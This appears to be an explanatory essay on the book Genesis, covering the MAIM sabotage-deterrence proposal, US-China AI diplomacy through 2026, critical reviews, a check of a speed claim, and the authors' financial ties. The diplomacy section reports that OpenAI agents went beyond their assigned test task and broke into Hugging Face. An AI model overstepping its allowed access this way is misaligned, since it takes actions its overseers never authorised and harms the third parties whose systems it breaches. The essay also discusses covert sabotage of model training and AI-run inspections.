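Schmidt wrote his next proposal, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. It relies on the threat of sabotage, rather than a treaty, to prevent the race. The Foreign Affairs essay had treated sabotage as one of the race's dangers.

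"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper Schmidt wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that a state trying to build a superintelligence alone endangers its rivals, because it could either dominate them or lose control of the machine. Its rivals therefore have good reason to disable the project before it is finished, and states that expect this have little reason to start one.

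The rivals would begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, in which hackers or insiders tamper with a model's training so that it performs worse than expected. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on a data center's cooling or power supply. The next steps would be missile strikes on data centers and then wider hostilities, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missile strikes would probably be unnecessary. They believe the superpowers are already in this position, because large data centers are easy to find and hard to defend.

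The possibility of sabotage changes the two-state example, even in the version where A would rather win alone. If B is careful and would disable A's rushed project, rushing is worth perhaps 2 to A instead of 12. If B rushes, a careful A can disable B's project, so caution is worth perhaps 5 to A instead of 0. A is now better off being careful whatever B does, so it no longer needs to trust B.

This requires each side to distinguish an attempt to build superintelligence from a data center that runs ordinary chatbots. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. An AI might carry out these inspections, reading the code on site and reporting only whether the project complied. This would be a modest form of AI managing AI, since people would still decide how to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to spell out which actions would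 provoke which response, and to build data centers far from cities.

The main criticism is that the milder threats may not last. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues had already responded to part of this criticism. They estimate that an underground data center would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. They also suggest that states agree not to fortify their projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

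That answer is reasonable about bunkers but weak about computer security. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want much better protection against terrorists who might steal a model, and the same protection would help keep out a rival's saboteurs. If it worked, governments would have fewer options short of missiles.

### Diplomacy from 2024 to 2026

Governments have agreed on much less. In November 2024, days before *Genesis* came out, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, must make decisions about nuclear weapons. Reiss calls the two countries' other AI talks that year unproductive. The nuclear pledge was probably easy to make because neither leader wanted to give up control of those decisions.

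The next step came when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that President Trump initially wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", while Xi wanted it always under human control. Xi's position may be sincere, but it also suits a country that is behind in AI, since limits would hold back the leading country more.

China and the United States agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, adds that they would also sign a memorandum on preventing military crises, but says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish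 AI dialogue* (2026) used "artificial intelligence". An American reference to "super intelligence" in these agreements therefore doesn't mean a machine more intelligent than any human.

A channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. During a test that summer, OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their assigned task and broken into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese company, Beijing might have taken it for an American attack, and a quick call could have explained what had happened. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would count. In mid-November it was still unclear who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

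The channel also does little about the fear that a rival is racing in secret. Shortly before the summit, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposed a way to deal with that fear. Shlomit Wagman, a Harvard fellow who used to work on international rules against money laundering, thinks the two countries could agree on warning signs without agreeing on values or a speed limit. The signs might include a rapid rise in the amount of AI research that AI does by itself, or an unusual jump in the use of chips. If they appeared, both countries would slow or pause specified kinds of work. Inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation, as long as the risks and consequences of cheating made compliance the better choice. In the two-state example, this would raise *p* and lower the reward for rushing. The difficulty is that a growing share of AI research happens inside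 companies' own computers, where a foreign government can't easily measure it.

Other countries sought a broader agreement. On November 9, six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security with ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. But The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), reported no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

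The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington and Beijing also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods is easier than limiting development, because a good safety test can help both sides without slowing either. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump still opposed global rules when he and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19.

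After that meeting, Bessent also said that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved", as AsiaOne reports in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This covers far more than the nuclear pledge of 2024 and is close to what Schmidt and Allison had asked for at Harvard, but it is also looser. An officer who approves a machine's list of targets without time to check it would still count as involved, and "major" would need a definition. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

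The United States and China kept competing over AI during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent told CNBC that this competition would not affect the military agreement. He also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead, which he called the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

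## How reviewers judged the book, 2024 to 2025

The first reviewers of *Genesis* wrote long before the diplomacy of 2026, so they could judge only how well the book supported its claims. Reviewers in the trade press, which booksellers and librarians use to decide what to buy, mostly found the support thin.

### The trade press on evidence

The first review, in Publishers Weekly in August 2024, was also the harshest. Its reviewer called the book a "warmed-over consideration" of AI that adds nothing significant to the debate, and objected mainly that Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt speculate a great deal and offer very little evidence. For example, the reviewer thought they based their expectation of sentient machines only on faith in technological progress.

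A sentence that Daniel Smith quotes in his review for The Times of Israel's blogs supports this complaint. In it, "Genesis" predicts that AI systems will reach conclusions about the universe, people and intelligent machines, "developing a rudimentary self-consciousness in the process". But a system can reach conclusions about itself without being conscious, as when a car's computer reports that its own battery is low.

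Publishers Weekly also called the advice to develop AI in line with humanity's "moral convictions" a "vague cop-out". This is a little unfair, because the last chapter compares written rules, human feedback and learning from observation as ways to teach a machine values. But the chapter leaves open who should choose those values, and the criticism is fair on that point.

Kirkus Reviews was kinder that October, with a verdict of "Astute if often oddball insights." Its reviewer found ingenious ideas in the long section on how people might live without work, but expected readers to be puzzled by the authors' conviction that AI's builders foresee a golden age of abundance. Whether or not the builders are right, that is one of the book's safer claims about them. In the same month Dario Amodei, one of those builders, published an essay predicting that AI could defeat most diseases and lift billions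 of people out of poverty.

According to Library Journal, "Genesis" presents AI as an unstoppable force that will soon be beyond most people's comprehension, but without persuasive or scientific arguments. Its reviewer warned that some readers may find the book never gets past hypothesis. Any book about the future has to speculate, but the claim that AI is unstoppable needs an argument, because if people could stop it, Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt's preference for no AGI over a misaligned one would be a reason to try.

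### Warmer reviews from business and diplomacy

Ajit Balakrishnan reviewed the book for the Indian newspaper Business Standard in December 2024. He doubted that another book on AI could offer him anything, but changed his mind within ten minutes, reasoning that anything written by such an experienced trio had to be wise. Kissinger's experience is good evidence about how rival governments behave, but it is little evidence about whether engineers can build safeguards into every AI system, as the book demands. Balakrishnan also reports that the book calls for regulators to ensure that training data is inclusive and that the public can scrutinize training methods, which he remarks is a lot for policymakers to do.

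In January 2025 Reiss wrote in The Spectator that the book left him wondering whether the months before August 1914 had felt like this. He called it an "impassioned warning" but doubted both of its proposals for joint control. By his account, Genesis gives humanity a decade "at most" to get things right and admits that a balance among competing states would take a Herculean effort.

Sean Coleman, a retired naval officer, reviewed the book even more warmly that February in *Artificial Intelligence, Hope, and the Human Spirit*, published in the journal American Diplomacy. He found the part about corporate power most compelling. He writes that companies such as OpenAI, Google and Baidu have so much talent and computing power that democratic governments could be "enfeebled", and he asks whether these companies should count as almost sovereign.

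Coleman also writes that Kissinger hoped for rules like the nuclear nonproliferation treaties, while Schmidt and Mundie doubted that such agreements could keep up with AI. This contrast is doubtful, because Kissinger and Graham Allison had argued in 2023 that AI agreements could not copy the nuclear treaties.

The New York Journal of Books review was more mixed. The reviewer thought the hyperbole conveyed the scale of the change but sometimes took the book into "techno-theological territory", with talk of AI as a philosophical co-ruler and even first contact with alien life. The reviewer also wrote that deference to Kissinger's legacy "sometimes blunts critical interrogation". Kirkus had likewise called the opening tribute to Kissinger "worshipful".

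### A reader versed in AI risk

Peter McCluskey, who already took the dangers of AI seriously, posted his review on December 31, 2024. He thought the authors were mostly right about how much AI matters, but he found the book "frustratingly abstract and vague". For instance, he couldn't tell whether they thought human extinction would be worse than the end of democracy.

Views on whether extinction is much worse than dictatorship would affect policy. A world body that could inspect and shut down any data center might make extinction less likely, but a dictator who captured it would have enormous power. People might accept that risk if they think extinction is far worse, but perhaps not if they think the two are about equally bad. *Genesis* considers a world licensing body, so its readers need to know how Kissinger, Mundie and Schmidt would weigh the two risks.

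McCluskey was also suspicious of a sentence about the "years, months, weeks, and days" before the first superintelligence, because it suggests that superintelligence will arrive on a particular day. The wording may just be for effect, but the book's argument about rivalry relies on a similar assumption. A government has more reason to fear second place if the race has a finish line. If AI improves gradually, a country a few months behind will have nearly the same abilities, unless the leader can use its AI to extend the lead.

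He found one passage clear and novel. It suggests that armies may target people less once people no longer affect the outcome of a war. This may be too hopeful. In the Second World War, air forces bombed cities partly to break the public's will, and an enemy could still want to do that if machines did all the fighting.

McCluskey's other main criticism was that the book made claims about current AI that "were discredited several years ago". He quoted two passages as examples and blamed the problem partly on the delay between writing and publication.

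*Genesis* predicts phases in which machine intelligence "may feel eerily similar to the intelligence of the animals". McCluskey thought this was plausible for the best AI of 2021 or 2022, but he thought AI was more like a human child by the end of 2024. He is right that the prediction came late, though a child is not a good comparison either. The models of 2024 could write working computer programs, which few children can do, but failed at simple puzzles that many children can solve.

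The second passage says that researchers have "lately" been working on groundedness, a reliable relationship between a machine's representations and reality. McCluskey replied that the field had increasingly treated this as a solved problem since 2022. If groundedness includes getting facts right, he overestimated the models. In October 2024 OpenAI published SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for AI models, and its own o1-preview answered fewer than half correctly. The problem was older than "lately" suggests, but researchers still had good reason to work on it.

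Still, McCluskey thought the book was "somewhat important". The book refers without criticism to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had warned for years that superintelligence could wipe out humanity. McCluskey expected Kissinger's reputation to make some political and military leaders take such warnings more seriously. The reactions of Reiss, a former diplomat, and Coleman, a former officer, suggest that the book could appeal to such readers, though neither says it changed his mind. Kissinger's name can also put people off. Losey had mixed feelings about him because of the Vietnam War, and tried the book only after Schmidt's many videos persuaded him.

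### "120 million times faster"

Smith quotes the book's claim that AI supercomputers, on average, already process information "120 million times faster" than human brains, and Kirkus repeats the figure. Neither explains what the figure measures.

The obvious measure is calculations per second. A researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy consulted more than 30 experts on how many a computer would need to match the brain at performing tasks. He concluded that 10¹⁵, or a million billion, would probably be enough with the right software, and that more than 10²¹ was unlikely to be necessary. He put the speed of Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer, at about 4 × 10¹⁷. Innovations Report's *Super speeds for super AI* gives 9.95 × 10¹⁸ for Frontier, an American supercomputer, when using the less precise arithmetic that suits AI.

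The table also compares speed in two other ways. Smith quotes Bill Gates on how fast signals travel, and the last row uses typical figures for a neuron and a computer chip.

| What is compared | Brain | Machine | Machine's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second, Fugaku | 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 400 times |
| Calculations per second, Frontier | 10¹⁵ | 9.95 × 10¹⁸ | about 10,000 times |
| Speed of an electrical signal | not given | not given | 100,000 times |
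| Steps per second in one component | about 200 | about 2 billion | 10 million times |

None of these comes close to 120 million. For Frontier to be that much faster, the brain would have to perform only about 83 billion calculations per second. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so perhaps someone counted one calculation per second for each neuron, though this is only a guess. That would be a poor way to count, since a single neuron can combine signals from thousands of others. The true ratio is very uncertain. If matching the brain took 10²¹ calculations per second, the brain would be about 100 times faster than Frontier.

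Calculations per second don't measure intelligence, since a supercomputer can use just as many to forecast the weather. The time AI takes to do a particular job would be a more useful measure. An AI model that reads a treaty in five seconds is 720 times faster than a diplomat who needs an hour. That difference is enough to support the book's point that AI could outpace human decisions, and the larger number adds only false precision.

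### The authors' interests

McCluskey recommends *Genesis* to readers who respect Kissinger's forecasts much more than those of people connected with technology companies, although two of its three authors have such connections. Smith wrote before publication that the authors' optimism "may be colored by their interests". He didn't specify which interests, but he later quoted the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that entrepreneurs naturally praise what they create.

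Schmidt was an early investor in Anthropic (Anthropic, 2021). Unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Eric Schmidt’s Anthropic stake set for huge windfall* (2026) said he invested tens of millions of dollars when the company was worth $461 million and owns about 1% of it. It was unclear whether he had sold any shares. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, which made 1% worth nearly $10 billion. *Eric Schmidt’s path to a $20 billion Anthropic windfall* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that the stake could be worth $20 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion.

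Schmidt's stake was worth far less when the book came out, since investors valued all of Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024. But he was already an investor when Amodei showed Kissinger one of the company's models.

Mundie had ties to OpenAI, a rival of Anthropic. At an event on December 9, 2024, the think tank CSIS introduced him as an adviser to OpenAI (CSIS, *Book Launch*, 2024). Three days later he discussed the book in San Francisco with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive (Commonwealth Club, *Craig Mundie with Sam Altman*, 2024). The business magazine Worth credits Mundie with helping to bring about Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI. His biography on the American publisher's page mentions his advice to Microsoft and his work with young AI companies, but not OpenAI. Schmidt's biography there doesn't mention Anthropic.

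The same page carries praise from Altman and Gates, as well as Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft and James Manyika of Google. Nadella, whose company sells AI tools, writes that the book's questions are best answered by "placing intelligent tools and technologies in the hands of people". Nobody quoted there mentions the book's argument that no AGI would be better than a misaligned one. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these show that the industry's leaders were comfortable with *Genesis*, but not that its arguments are right.

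Schmidt's financial interests don't make the book's arguments wrong, and readers can check the reasoning about why two rivals might race without trusting him. His interests matter more where readers have to take the authors' word, as with the claim that nobody can stop AI or the prediction that it could bring abundance, both of which make AI companies look more valuable. A licensing system could also help established companies, which can more easily afford to comply.

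Other parts of the book go against those interests. Balakrishnan quotes its warning that AI companies may gain "totalizing" economic, military and political power, and Schmidt would presumably lose a fortune in a world without AGI. A general warning about a product's power could plausibly double as advertising, but this is less plausible for a recommendation that would stop the company from building the product.

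### Agreement and disagreement

Admirers and critics agree that the book is hard to read. Losey recommends it but says it takes concentration, while McCluskey complains of its "peculiarly alien writing style". Most reviewers also value its questions more than its answers, though Losey sees an outline of solutions in it.

Losey and McCluskey disagree about how well the book explains AI. Losey, a lawyer, found the sections on AI "beautifully explained" and the strategy and philosophy more difficult, but McCluskey thought the descriptions of current AI were the weakest part. Both could be right, since an explanation can be clear but out of date, and a reader new to the subject is less likely to notice that it is out of date.

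Reviewers disagreed most sharply about alignment. The New York Journal of Books praised the need to align AI with human values as the book's "one key insight", while Publishers Weekly dismissed much the same idea as a cop-out. The idea is useful to readers who have never considered the problem, but *Genesis* offers much less to those who already accept it and want to know how to align AI and whose values to use.
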